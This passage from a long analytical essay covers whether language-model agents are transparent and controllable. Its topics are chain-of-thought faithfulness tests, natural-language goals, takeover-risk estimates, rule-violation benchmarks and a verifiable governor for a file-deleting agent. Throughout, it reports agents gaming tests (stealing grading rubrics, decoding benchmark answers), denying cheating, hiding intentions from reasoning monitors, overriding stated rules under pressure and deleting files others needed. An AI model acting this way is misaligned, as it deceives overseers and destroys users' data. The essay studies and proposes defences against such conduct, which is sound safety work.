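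US Naval Reserve pilots who evaluated these explanations found them extremely helpful for checking the simulated pilot's behaviour. But Debrief can miss a reason that depends on a fact being absent, much as chunking can. Removing facts one at a time would also miss cases in which either of two facts was enough on its own.

Even a correct trace can explain little. If an ACT-R agent skips the backup check because deleting at once has a higher utility, that utility is the cause, but an engineer would need the history of rewards to understand it. A rule name like G0034 is no more informative. Chunking shortens the trace but removes the intermediate reasons, because, according to the Soar manual, one learned rule can replace hundreds of rule firings.

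People do not always benefit from a true explanation, either. Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, describes an agent that fetches its own staff card to get coffee from the kitchen. The full explanation has six parts, including that a colleague whose office has coffee was away. If someone asks why the agent chose its own card instead of a colleague's, it needs only two of those parts to answer: it had its own card and preferred to use it.

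In a study with 104 participants, shorter explanations produced more trust than full ones, but neither produced significantly more trust than no explanation. In two of six scenarios, people given the full explanation were less confident that the system had acted correctly than people given none. These results are a reason to keep explanations short, but they can't show whether an explanation is true because they concern how people felt about the system.

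### Three claims about a written plan

In a language model agent, one model call writes the plan and another reads it. For example, the Planner might write "Delete budget_old.xlsx. The log lists a copy on disk B", and a second call might then issue the delete command. The scaffold doesn't guarantee that the Planner chose deletion because of the backup, or that the mention of the backup affected the second call's output.

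Someone who calls this agent transparent could be making any of three claims, and each needs its own test.

| Claim | Test | Evidence against the claim |
|---|---|---|
| People can read the plan | Ask colleagues to state what the agent intends and why | They can't follow it, or they disagree |
| The next call uses the plan | Change the plan to "Keep budget_old.xlsx" and leave everything else alone | The agent deletes the file anyway |
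| The plan gives the real cause | Rename the file `budget_2026.xlsx`, leave the log alone and rerun the Planner | The Planner now spares the file |

Because a model's output varies, a team would have to repeat the second and third tests many times and compare how often the agent deletes the file.

A plan can pass the second test and fail the third. The Planner may choose the file because of the word "old" but write about the backup, and the next call may then delete the file because of what the Planner wrote. Conversely, the Planner may give its real reason, but the next call may ignore the plan because it can see the whole file listing, like the module in He and Wu's experiments that could read everything.

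Most of the evidence so far comes from similar tests on reasoning within a single call. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) proposes that AI developers report a readability score from 0 (unintelligible) to 4 (easy to follow), assigned by a language model whose ratings researchers have checked against people's. The paper mentions an OpenAI report on misaligned agent activity that printed "translations" beside some sub-agents' reasoning, presumably because the original was hard to follow.

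Researchers test whether a model uses its written reasoning by cutting the reasoning short or inserting a mistake, then checking whether the answer changes. They also reword the reasoning while keeping its meaning. If the model then does worse, the original wording carried information that an ordinary reader would miss. To test whether the reasoning gives the real cause of an answer, they add a hint to the question, find the cases where the hint changes the answer, and check whether the reasoning mentions it.

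Davies and Bearman stress that no single test catches every kind of unfaithful reasoning. A model may need to write some text to reach its answer even though the text doesn't describe how it got there. Cutting that text short would lower the model's accuracy, but the drop wouldn't show that the text describes the model's reasoning correctly.

### What the tests have found

Research on small and early models gave little reason to trust their written reasoning, and in the ReAct experiments the content of the thoughts hardly mattered. *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (2026) finds that larger models follow their written steps more, whatever their post-training (the later training that shapes a model's behaviour). *Lie to Me* (2026) cites an earlier comparison in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than models without reasoning training. But that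 comparison used only one set of exam questions and one kind of hint, which tests whether a model goes along with the user.

The newest results are less encouraging. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) measures monitorability, which is how well a reader can detect a property of the model's behaviour from its reasoning. The reader was another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which had to judge, for example, whether a hint had influenced an answer, which theorems a solution had used, or whether Astra had cheated on a coding task. The researchers gave it only the reasoning, only the actions and final outputs, or everything.

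Readers who saw the reasoning did much better than those who saw only actions and outputs. However, Astra's reasoning was less informative than Sol's for most lengths of reasoning, mainly because Astra wrote less, and sometimes nothing. In several tests, the gap largely closed when the researchers compared longer pieces of reasoning.

The gap did not close in two tests. One of them added patients' opinions to health questions. The opinions shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave a rationale that looked independent of them. Yet Astra's final answers in that test acknowledged the opinions' influence more often than Sol's did. A team that checks only the reasoning could therefore miss an influence that the agent acknowledges in its reply.

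How well a model's written reasoning explains its actions probably depends heavily on how hard the task is. If a task is too hard for a model to do without writing, the model has to do at least some of the work in the text. On an easy task, it can settle on an answer first and justify it afterwards. The UK AI Security Institute estimated that, without written reasoning, Astra could solve maths problems that take a person up to 30.9 minutes, and Sol could solve ones that take up to 3.6 minutes. A person would decide whether to delete one old file in far less than half an hour. Maths problems are a poor guide to file management, but a model that writes a plan for such a deletion may well not have needed to.

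Experiments also show that a model's preference often stops changing well before its text announces a choice. *Reasoning Theater* (2026), another study of when answers form inside a model, notes that it is still difficult to predict when the reasoning will be unfaithful.

Training can make a model's written reasoning more or less faithful. Davies and Bearman warn that if developers penalise particular content in the reasoning, a model may learn to leave out its bad intentions instead of giving them up. They also report that Anthropic's scores for unfaithful reasoning have been improving in its more powerful models, while OpenAI found a decline in some scenarios with Astra. The companies use different tests, so these trends do not show whose models reason more faithfully. Davies and Bearman want developers to publish results from before and after post-training, which would at least show how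 that stage affects a given model.

Faithful reasoning would not be enough if nobody could judge it. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) had three open models look for security flaws in code. A jury of three OpenAI models then rated each analysis as correct, partially correct or incorrect. The jury had the code, the reasoning, the open model's answer and a reference answer.

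For the smallest model, DeepSeek-14B, the jury's ratings matched a human expert's 42% of the time, compared with 53% if it had rated every analysis "correct". Across all three models, the jury identified only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses. In one that it missed, the model had argued that certain hidden characters would make a program copy too much text into too little space. The jury accepted this unanimously, although the commands that measured and copied the text would all have stopped at the same character. Two people with the same material agreed moderately well with each other, so the task was not hopeless.

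The reasoning may still have been faithful even though the jury failed. When Li and colleagues suppressed an internal signal linked to finding a vulnerability, the model changed its verdict in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they suppressed random signals. This is modest evidence that the stated step had some connection to the answer.

Their second experiment had the opposite result. They added hints from a supposed authority to factual questions, and a monitor correctly identified which answers had changed. But a simple rule that looked only at the final answer did just as well, so the monitor's success is no evidence that the reasoning helped. A team that reads its disk agent's plans to catch bad deletions should also check how many it would catch from the proposed commands alone.

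It should also check whether the text is the original reasoning or a summary. Some providers release only a summary, and Li and colleagues point out that a summary can remove hesitation and self-correction or make an argument look more coherent than it was. A plan could then score well for readability because another model had rewritten it.

### Is a translation enough?

The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* that the stored text of a language model agent makes it interpretable even if the model inside is not. In their view, the agent keeps its beliefs, desires and plans as sentences, and the scaffold determines what role each sentence plays, so people can find out what the agent is trying to do by reading its memory. How the model turns a goal into a plan may be opaque, but we explain what people do by their beliefs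 and desires even though the neurons behind their plans are opaque too.

One objection is that a sentence in an agent's memory need not mean what it appears to mean. A programmer could modify BabyAGI, a 2023 agent, so that the scaffold stores the opposite of every task and reverses it again on retrieval. The memory would then contain "Do not write a poem" when the agent was about to write one. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that the stored words need not have their ordinary meanings, as long as people can recover a translation from the agent's architecture. In this case, the code that reverses the tasks provides the translation.

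This works for the poem because ordinary code does the reversing. In most agents, though, the next step is a model call, and the code shows only that the call receives the plan. To find out how the call responds to "Delete old drafts", a team has to change the sentence and watch what happens, as in the second test above. The response may also vary with the rest of the context. Agent templates likewise show which module receives which text but not what the module does with it, though Liu and colleagues promise "a tremendous degree of interpretability" from theirs.

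Even a perfect translation wouldn't settle the third claim, because it would show the team what the plan leads to but not why the Planner wrote it. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini could reply that the team doesn't need to know why, as long as it can read the plan before the agent acts. That is a good reply for a single deletion, but a much weaker one if the team wants to predict what the agent will do next month. Suppose the agent spares a file and gives the missing backup as its reason, when the real reason was the word "important" in the file's name. The team will then wrongly expect it to spare other files without backups.

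Their own argument depends on such predictions. They expect that if GPT-4 lists the pros and cons of a plan, the list will reliably match how GPT-4 would change the plan in other circumstances. The hint experiments test this kind of claim about faithfulness.

They also discuss a 2023 study in which models followed a bias in the prompt without mentioning it. They reply that nobody would give a language agent a biased prompt, and that GPT-4 did not make the same mistakes when they tried similar prompts. The first answer doesn't account for how much text an agent reads that its developers didn't write, such as file names, emails and messages from colleagues. The second looks weaker now that Astra, a much newer model, has made the same kind of omission in some tests.

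The stored text is still useful because people can read it. They can notice an openly bad plan, and they can edit the text in an experiment. If a plan passes the second test, they can also use it to judge what the agent will probably do next.

### When modules exchange vectors

Modules can communicate without words. Instead of the sentence "The log lists a copy on disk B", a log reader could send the delete module a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers taken from inside the model. Davies and Bearman discuss research models that use vectors this way in their internal reasoning. They expect commercial pressure to adopt such designs because skipping language could make models faster and more capable, though no developer has confirmed using one in a leading model.

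If modules exchanged vectors, nobody could read the messages directly, and there would be no stated reason to compare with the real one. Researchers could still test whether the next module used a message, since He and Wu's swap test already worked on numerical messages. Debrief's method would also still work, because it only requires changing the facts and observing the decision. For example, a team could remove the backup from the log, rerun the agent and see whether it still deleted the file.

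Such experiments take time and test only what someone thought to test. A person skimming a written plan might happen to notice that the agent had confused two folders, but nobody will notice that in a list of numbers.

The translation that Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini rely on would also be harder to recover. The scaffold would show where the vector went, but its meaning would come only from training, and retraining either module could change it. A team could train another model to turn the vectors into sentences, or use existing tools for reading a model's internal states. But a decoder can be wrong, and its sentences could be as ambiguous as the log reader's report about the nightly backup.

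Ordinary code would have the same difficulty, because it can't compare two dates stored in a vector unless something decodes them first. A team that wanted the speed of vectors could let the modules use them while searching the disk, but still require a written record that code can check against the log before any deletion.

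## Does writing the goal in plain language solve goal specification?

The disk agent's plans start from a goal that somebody wrote in English, such as "tidy the team's shared disk". Developers of earlier AI systems usually had to express a goal as a formula or a numerical reward, and the systems often satisfied it in ways nobody wanted. In 2023, some researchers argued that language model agents largely avoid this problem, because people can instruct them in the words they would use with a colleague.

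### The optimistic case

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss two ways training can give an AI system the wrong goal. In reward misspecification, the reward fails to capture what the designers want. In one experiment, researchers wanted an agent to stack red Lego bricks on blue ones and rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside. The agent instead learned to turn the red brick upside down. In goal misgeneralization, the reward is right, but the agent learns a different goal that was correlated with it during training. One agent learned to open chests in an environment where keys were scarce. When researchers moved it to an environment with plenty of keys, it also collected keys for their own sake.

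According to Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, an agent whose goal is a sentence avoids both problems. Nobody has to design a reward for stacking, because "Put the red Legos on top of the blue Legos" is enough for a model that has learned what stacking is. Such a goal keeps its meaning in a new environment, and the model has learned that keys are only a means of opening chests. If a colour and a shape always occurred together in the examples, the designers can say which one matters. People can also read the agent's stored plans and stop dangerous ones, though this depends on how faithful the plans are.

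To estimate how much this reduces the risk of catastrophe, they start from a 2021 report by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith. They consider only catastrophes in which people lose control of an AI system, and assume somebody builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), an agent that can pursue complex long-term plans for a wide range of goals. Each probability in the table also assumes the claims in the rows above it are true.

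| Proposition | Carlsmith | Large reductions | Smaller reductions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI that is unlikely to seek power is much harder to build than similar AGI that is not | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| Some systems meet inputs that cause them to seek power | 0.65 | 0.325 | 0.49 |
| They permanently disempower humanity | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
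| All four (product) | about 10% | about 0.05% | about 1.9% |

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini expect language agents to lower the first and third probabilities "very substantially" and the second moderately. In the column of large reductions, the first and third are divided by ten and the second by two, which makes the result 200 times lower than Carlsmith's. In the last column, the first and third are cut by 50% and the second by 25%, which makes it about 5 times lower. Their overall estimate, a roughly tenfold reduction, lies in between. They present the numbers as an illustration and admit that precise probabilities are hard to assign. The revised figures also include their forecast that developers would widely use language agents, which has held up well.

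The reduction in the third row looks too large. The probability in that row applies to worlds where alignment has turned out to be hard and some systems already seek power. In most such worlds, the written goals have presumably failed to govern the agents, so reading the agents' stored text would be a less reliable way to catch them. If the third row stays at 0.40, the totals become about 0.5% and 3.7%.

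### Natural language alignment

Seth Herd, who has a background in cognitive science, made a related case the same year and called the approach natural language alignment. Herd had worked on a project that combined ACT-R with neural networks, and used a diagram from it to explain where a language model fits. In Herd's mapping, the language model takes the role of ACT-R's procedural component, which selects the next step, and the scaffold supplies memory, perception and action.

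People can write ethical goals for such an agent, and Herd thought that GPT-4 weighed ethical and practical goals much as a well-informed person would. They can also include corrigibility as a goal, meaning that the agent lets people correct or stop it. A major attraction was that this would take little extra work, since Herd expected developers to build these agents anyway and a goal in English requires no new training method.

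Herd was more cautious than Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, and had already become slightly less optimistic since an earlier post. Writing goals in plain language works only as long as the model at the centre has no goals of its own, and it doesn't prevent the agent's interpretation of its goals from changing as it learns. Herd also thought the agent shouldn't be the only judge of whether it was violating its goals. Plain English can also produce conflicts that its writer didn't intend. Herd noticed that an instruction never to change its goals might make an agent more stable, but could also give it a reason to resist correction.

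### What a goal formula leaves out

Researchers in symbolic planning had been writing explicit goals for decades, in logic instead of English. *The First Law of Robotics* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994) describes a case very close to the disk agent. Somebody tells a software robot to reduce disk use below 90%, and it does so by deleting irreplaceable files without backing them up to tape. The goal mentions only disk use, so a plan that destroys the files satisfies it as well as one that backs them up first.

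One remedy would be a utility function, which ranks every possible outcome. Weld and Etzioni avoid using one because the planner might have to examine every plan to find the best. Instead, they add two kinds of condition to the goal and accept any plan that meets both the original goal and the added conditions.

A "don't disturb" condition forbids the agent to make a statement false at any point. In slightly simplified notation, the backup rule is

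$$\text{dont-disturb}(\text{on-tape}(f) \vee \text{file}(f))$$

For every file $f$, either a copy is on tape or the file still exists. Let $W_0$ be the state of the world at the start and $W_j$ the state after the $j$-th of $n$ actions. A plan satisfies dont-disturb($C$) if, for every instance $C\theta$ of the condition (here, for each particular file),

$$W_0 \models C\theta \;\Rightarrow\; W_j \models C\theta \quad \text{for } j = 1, \ldots, n$$

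where $\models$ means that the statement holds in that state. The agent therefore answers only for damage that it causes. If a colleague deleted a file without a backup last week, the agent doesn't have to recover it. These conditions also can't contradict each other, since an agent that does nothing satisfies all of them.

A "restore" condition is weaker. It has to hold again only when the plan ends, and the goal $G$ can override it:

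$$W_0 \models C\theta \;\Rightarrow\; (W_n \models C\theta \ \text{ or } \ G \models \neg C\theta)$$

For example, an agent that decompresses old files to search them should compress them again afterwards, unless the user asked for decompressed files. The planner first finds a plan for the goal, then adds cleanup steps. If it can't complete a cleanup step, it drops that step and keeps the rest of the plan.

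So the two conditions have different priorities. "Don't disturb" overrides the user's goal, which overrides "restore". If the agent can get below 90% only by deleting files that have no backup, it should refuse.

To enforce "don't disturb", the planner compares each effect of an action with each condition before it adds the action to the plan. If the effect would violate a condition, the planner has four options:

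- **Disavow:** accept the action if its effect was already true at the start, for instance because the file had already gone.
- **Confront:** prevent the circumstances in which the action does harm, for instance by moving the file out of the trash before emptying it.
- **Evade:** make another part of the condition true, for instance by copying the file to tape.
- **Refuse:** leave the action out and look for another way to reach the goal.

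When the planner considers deleting a paper that has no copy on tape, only the last two options are available, because the paper exists and the delete command always removes it.

### What common sense repairs

The planner can protect only what someone has written down. It also assumes that the initial state is fully known, that nobody else changes anything, and that each action's description lists all its effects. Copying a file to tape may not produce a usable backup if the tape is damaged, a colleague edits the file during the copy, or the file needs a password that only one person knows. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, used the term "qualification problem" for the difficulty of listing everything that could stop an action from working.

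Goals have a similar difficulty. "Delete files that nobody has used for a year" needs exceptions for tax records, software licences and the files of a colleague on parental leave, and someone could always think of another exception.

A language model's common sense fills in many of the assumptions that a goal leaves unstated. A capable model will probably look for backups before deleting files, even if nobody tells it to, because people often write about losing files. It can also guess that it should compress the old files again, or recognise an error message about a damaged tape without a rule for it. To this extent, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini were right, since people no longer have to turn every unstated assumption into logic.

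But common sense can't supply a fact the agent has no access to, such as the colleague's leave. The model may also know that people dislike losing their only copy of a file and that the user wants the disk below 90%, but common sense doesn't settle which takes priority. A team can borrow the old distinction and write it into the prompt: "Never delete a file that has no backup, even if the disk stays full." This removes the ambiguity, although the rule is still only a sentence in a prompt.

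Common sense may also fail in situations without human precedent. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini imagine an agent that mines the seabed, out of contact with people, and discovers an unknown intelligent form of life that the mining harms. They concede a real danger that the agent would keep mining, but reply that a person might do the same and that designers could add automatic monitoring.

More ordinary failures still occur. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes a case from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the company launched in December 2026. An agent had to free up space in a cache shared by several programming teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report. If the agent could see that the file was in use, it already had the relevant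 knowledge, so more common sense would not have helped.

Users report similar losses. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about AI agents, and a language model classified 622 of them as involving destructive actions. The model rated 121 incidents as severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm. Nobody has verified the complaints or counted the tasks that went well, so the complaints can't show how common such losses are.

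### The same task with different models

If the written goal determined what an agent pursues, replacing one capable model with another should make little difference. Gray Swan measured how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, known as reward hacking, for instance by tampering with the program that scores them or crossing a boundary they should respect. According to Faisal, each model ran the same 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repetitions of each variant.

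| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

Small differences in this table mean little. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1%, with a margin of error from 1.2% to 7.8%. The difference between 0.8% and 62.8% is much too large to be chance, but the models' goals may not be the only cause. If the models ran in different scaffolds, that could explain part of it. A weaker model might also cheat more because it can't complete the task honestly.

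Two other studies help separate these explanations. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* gave 13 models multi-step tasks with tempting shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step. Cheating ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for a version of DeepSeek-R1. The researchers also compared two closely related DeepSeek models on the same tasks and in the same environments. The one whose later training relied on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful results, cheated substantially more.

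EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* measures models' ability to cheat separately from their inclination to do so. The researchers trained two open models, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B, on examples of exploits and then tested them on 13 new types. Both models found about 35% of the exploits when the prompt asked for them. Without that request, GPT-OSS still used exploits in about 25% of cases and Qwen in fewer than 5%.

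Part of what an agent pursues therefore lies in the model's weights. We would expect this from Herd's comparison with ACT-R. ACT-R's productions have utilities learned from reward, so two agents with the same goal in their buffers can act differently, as when the disk agent learned to skip the backup check. If a language model replaces the procedural component, its training can have a similar effect.

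In the language agents that Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini described in 2023, the scaffold has no reward function, but the model was still trained with one. They even use language models as examples of both problems. Models trained on human approval tend to adapt their answers to what they expect users to think. InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained to give helpful answers to harmless questions, also explained how to steal without getting caught. Their distinction between language agents and reinforcement learning agents is also less clear now, because developers train many of the models inside language agents with reinforcement learning.

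Such a model can learn to prioritise passing the check over doing the task. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) quotes a finding by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts at tasks from an early version of one benchmark. Its methods included elaborate attempts to steal the grading rubric. Anthropic found that the same model sometimes worked out which benchmark it was taking, then looked up the answers online and decoded them.

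A model that can identify its own test can probably also tell when it is running an agent, which weakens another of the optimists' premises. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini considered the worry that a future model might secretly promote its own goals from inside an agent. They replied that the model would not know that its outputs controlled an agent, and that it could make long-term plans only by storing them in readable memory.

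The rest of the context affects an agent's behavior, as do the weights, even without the long runs in which agents gradually lose a goal. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it. When the shared record showed that the cheat had succeeded, 94% cheated too. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labeled "rejected".

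The effect also carried over to other tasks. Vaid gave agents a new problem and an empty record. Of those that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those whose earlier record was also empty. A disk agent might likewise read in an old log that its predecessor met the 90% target by leaving a folder out of the measurement. It could then do the same, even if a colleague had marked the entry as a mistake.

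### Would clearer instructions be enough?

The optimists' best reply is that some of this cheating comes from badly written goals, which people can rewrite. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) told an earlier version of Astra that the task would evaluate "your ability to play chess" against the best chess programs. Astra used a chess engine in all 20 games and never mentioned this in its final output. Hoang suspected that a model trained to use tools might count them as part of its ability. When the prompt linked to a definition of "your own ability" as the model's own knowledge and reasoning, Astra did not use the engine in any of five games.

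To correct the Lego agent, its designers would have had to change the reward and train it again, whereas Hoang needed only a paragraph of English. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini prefer language agents to agents with purely learned goals, but say that building no agents at all may be safer. The low rates for some models in Gray Swan's tests also support their preference for language agents, since those rates show that a model can follow the intention behind a task nearly every time.

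But five games are not many. An agent that still cheated in 30% of games would have about a one-in-six chance of playing all five honestly. Ambiguity also doesn't explain all the cheating. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute caught all five leading models it tested cheating on cybersecurity tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked. A model that had only misunderstood the rules would have little reason to deny what it did.

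Written goals are therefore a real advantage, but they don't justify a tenfold reduction in the estimated risk. That would require the agent to follow the written goal even when the model's training pushes it towards something else, and the cheating results show that it often doesn't.

Rewriting a goal also requires somebody to notice the problem, which brings back the difficulty of listing exceptions. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) tests whether instructions also prevent exploits that their writer didn't anticipate. It plants detectable exploits in coding and other computer tasks and varies how much the prompt reveals about them. The disk agent could misinterpret the word "used" in its instructions. It might treat a file as unused because nobody has edited it for a year, although the team reads it every day. One more sentence would fix this, but the team may not think of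 adding it until the file is gone.

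## Which guarantees of control survive a language model in the loop?

Even if the team thinks of the missing sentence, adding it to the prompt is only a soft prohibition, making a bad deletion less likely. Soar also has hard prohibitions, which prevent it from selecting an operator no matter what other preferences favour it.

### How often agents break written rules

Recent tests show that models often break prohibitions stated in prompts and documents. *CCTU* (2026) gave models, including GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2, tasks that restricted how they could use their tools. Every model broke constraints in more than half of the tasks. Many of these constraints limited the number of tool calls or the content of the reply, so a typical violation would probably do little harm.

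Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, tested a rule with more at stake by having twelve models act as procurement chatbots, with an environmental regulation for large purchases in the system prompt. Certified suppliers cost nearly twice as much as uncertified ones. Financial incentives, demands from managers and pressure from employees each caused large failures to comply, and benchmark scores did not predict which models would fail.

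A rule can also disappear when the scaffold summarises a long conversation. According to *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026), the summary can omit a user's explicit prohibitions, and the system may then take the forbidden actions.

*Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed results. It contains 97 office scenarios in which an agent cannot finish its task without breaking a rule. For example, the agent might have to delete data that includes mailboxes under a legal hold. The best it can do within the rules is complete part of the task, stop and report. In one version the user states the rule, and in another the rule appears only in an internal document that the task points to. The researchers also ran each task with and without pressure to persist. To apply pressure, they told the agent not to stop until it had finished and sent it back to work up to six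 times.

| Share of runs that broke the rule | Without pressure to persist | With pressure to persist |
|---|---|---|
| Rule stated by the user | 4.7% | 8.5% |
| Rule in an internal document | 32.2% | 43.6% |

These are averages over 12 open models, and the models differ widely. When the rule was in a document and there was pressure to persist, GLM 5.3 broke it in 1.0% of runs and gpt-oss-120b in 89.7%. Lee and colleagues tested no proprietary models. Every scenario forces a conflict, so the rates don't show how often agents break rules in ordinary work.

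In 98.3% of the violations in the bottom right cell, the agent had read the rule before it first used a work tool. It had also written the rule down in its own reasoning in 87 of 98 sampled violations from that cell. Moving the rule from the user's message to a document increased violations most for destructive actions such as deleting data, by 38 percentage points even without pressure to persist.

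The tools in these scenarios had some hard checks, such as blocking a payment that lacked a second signature. But many of the tools also had an emergency option that required only a stated reason. The most common violation was using this option after the normal route had failed. If the model can invoke the exception itself, a hard prohibition again depends on the model choosing to obey it.

### Proving what an agent will choose

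Researchers working on BDI agents wanted proofs about an agent's behavior, not only a low violation rate. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2013) describes how to prove that an agent never chooses an action it believes to be unsafe. The method is model checking, in which a program checks whether a stated property holds in every possible run of a system.

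In a keynote paper, Dennis illustrates the idea with a robot with two rules. It should stop if it believes there is an obstacle, and follow the path if it believes there is a path. Its sensors can report an obstacle, a path, both or neither, so there are four cases to check. If they report both, the robot should stop, but nothing in the rules gives stopping priority. According to Dennis, the method typically finds errors of this kind, where the programmer has set the wrong priorities for events that happen at the same time.

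A cruise control for cars makes a fuller example. The agent's goal is to drive at the speed limit. Slightly simplified, Dennis and colleagues gave it these plans:

```
GOAL speed limit              IF safe AND driver uses neither pedal  DO accelerate; wait
GOAL speed limit              IF not safe OR driver uses a pedal     DO wait until that changes
NEW BELIEF not safe           IF driver is not braking               DO brake
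NEW BELIEF driver accelerates IF safe AND driver is not braking      DO accelerate
NEW BELIEF driver brakes                                             DO brake
```

Here `safe` means that the car is far enough behind the one in front. The property to prove is

$$\Box(\mathbf{A}\,\text{accelerate} \rightarrow \mathbf{B}\,\text{safe})$$

where $\Box$ means "at every moment", $\mathbf{A}$ that the agent has just taken an action, and $\mathbf{B}$ that it believes a statement. The proof has these steps:

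1. The researchers list every belief that can reach the agent from outside. There are four: the distance is safe, the car is at the speed limit, the driver is accelerating, and the driver is braking.
2. Whenever the agent acts, the model checker lets any of the 16 combinations of these beliefs arrive. This includes a driver who brakes and accelerates at once, since a faulty sensor could report that.
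3. The checker runs the agent's actual program on each combination and follows every branch until it finds no new states.
4. If the agent ever accelerates without believing that the distance is safe, the property is false, and the checker can show the run in which this happened.

Dennis and colleagues proved this property and a similar one for changing lanes. A careful reader could have predicted the result, because the program has only five plans and both plans that accelerate require `safe`. Longer programs are harder to check by eye. The same researchers had already tested a satellite-control agent in simulation and on hardware, but model checking still found cases that the tests had missed, such as a thruster that failed again after the agent had repaired it.

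The method is slow, however. Checking one satellite took 10 seconds and involved 33 states when nothing could fail. When any of three thrusters could fail, it took over an hour and involved 16,609 states.

### Beliefs and facts

A proof about the world would have to show $\Box\neg\text{bad}$, that nothing bad ever happens. Dennis and colleagues prove only $\Box\mathbf{B}\neg\text{bad}$, that the agent always believes nothing bad is happening. This makes the proof feasible, because they don't have to model roads, brakes and other drivers. But an agent with false beliefs can satisfy the property and still cause an accident.

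Suppose both cars travel at 30 metres per second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared. In the worst case, the car behind accelerates at 2 metres per second squared for one more second before it brakes, so it needs a gap of about 43 metres. If the programmer leaves that extra second out of the calculation of `safe`, any gap counts as safe. The agent might then accelerate two metres behind the car in front, even though the proof is still correct.

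Engineers can add facts about the world to such a proof as explicit assumptions. Dennis and colleagues proved that a rescue robot will eventually find a trapped person, assuming that its sensors and motors work and the person doesn't move. The proof fails without the last assumption. Assumptions about sensors rarely hold all the time, so later work added probabilities. *A stochastically verifiable autonomous control architecture with reasoning* (2016) describes a simplified BDI agent whose program converts automatically into a probabilistic model. Engineers can check this model before deploying the agent, and the agent can use it while running to predict the results of its options.

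Alignment researchers took an early interest in this work. In *Michael Fisher on verifying autonomous systems*, Muehlhauser (2014) interviewed Fisher for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI. Asked whether such agents would stay transparent as they grew, Fisher replied that the rules would remain fairly readable but that the proofs would not scale as well. The verified agent should therefore be as small as possible. In Fisher's systems, separate modules produced plans and the agent chose between them. Fisher also noted that some robot designers were adding a "monitor" or "governor" to assess each action before the robot took it.

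### A governor for the disk agent

A language model can take over the role of Fisher's planning modules, with the governor from Fan and Lan's scheme deciding what to do with its proposals. The full scheme also has a third step, in which the scaffold updates the stored state:

$$p_t = \text{LLM}(w_t, i_t, q_t), \qquad a_t = G(x_t, p_t), \qquad x_{t+1} = T(x_t, a_t, o_{t+1})$$

| Symbol | Meaning | On the shared disk |
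|---|---|---|
| $w_t$ | Working context at step $t$ | The instructions and the latest file listing |
| $i_t$ | Active intention | Tidy the finance folder |
| $q_t$ | Failure or recovery in progress | The last attempt to open a subfolder failed |
| $p_t$ | The model's proposal | "Delete budget.xlsx" |
| $x_t$ | Whole stored state, including memory and budgets | All of the stored items above, the backup records and a limit of 50 deletions a day |
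| $G$ | Governor | Code that checks the proposal against the records |
| $a_t$ | Authorised action | The deletion, or a refusal |
| $o_{t+1}$ | What the agent observes next | "File deleted" |
| $T$ | Update of the stored state | Record the deletion and reduce the day's allowance |

A simple governor could look like this:

```
G(x, p):
    if p is "list" or "read":   return p
    if p is "delete f"
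       and x lists a copy of f on another disk, newer than f's last edit
       and x allows another deletion today:
                                return p
    otherwise:                  return "refuse and tell the team"
```

The team can prove properties of this code without knowing anything about the model. Dennis and colleagues let every combination of beliefs reach their agent, and the same approach works if the checker lets every possible text arrive as a proposal. For any state $x$, proposal $p$ and file $f$,

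$$G(x, p) = \text{delete}(f) \;\Rightarrow\; x \text{ lists a newer copy of } f \text{ on another disk}$$

This holds however capable or careless the model is, so the team doesn't have to repeat the proof when it changes the model, though it would have to repeat any test of how often the model obeys its prompt. The team can prove the daily limit in the same way, as long as $T$ counts every deletion.

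The agent isn't guaranteed to ever finish tidying the disk, because the model might propose nothing useful and no governor can turn bad proposals into good ones. The guarantee that the agent won't take certain actions does survive.

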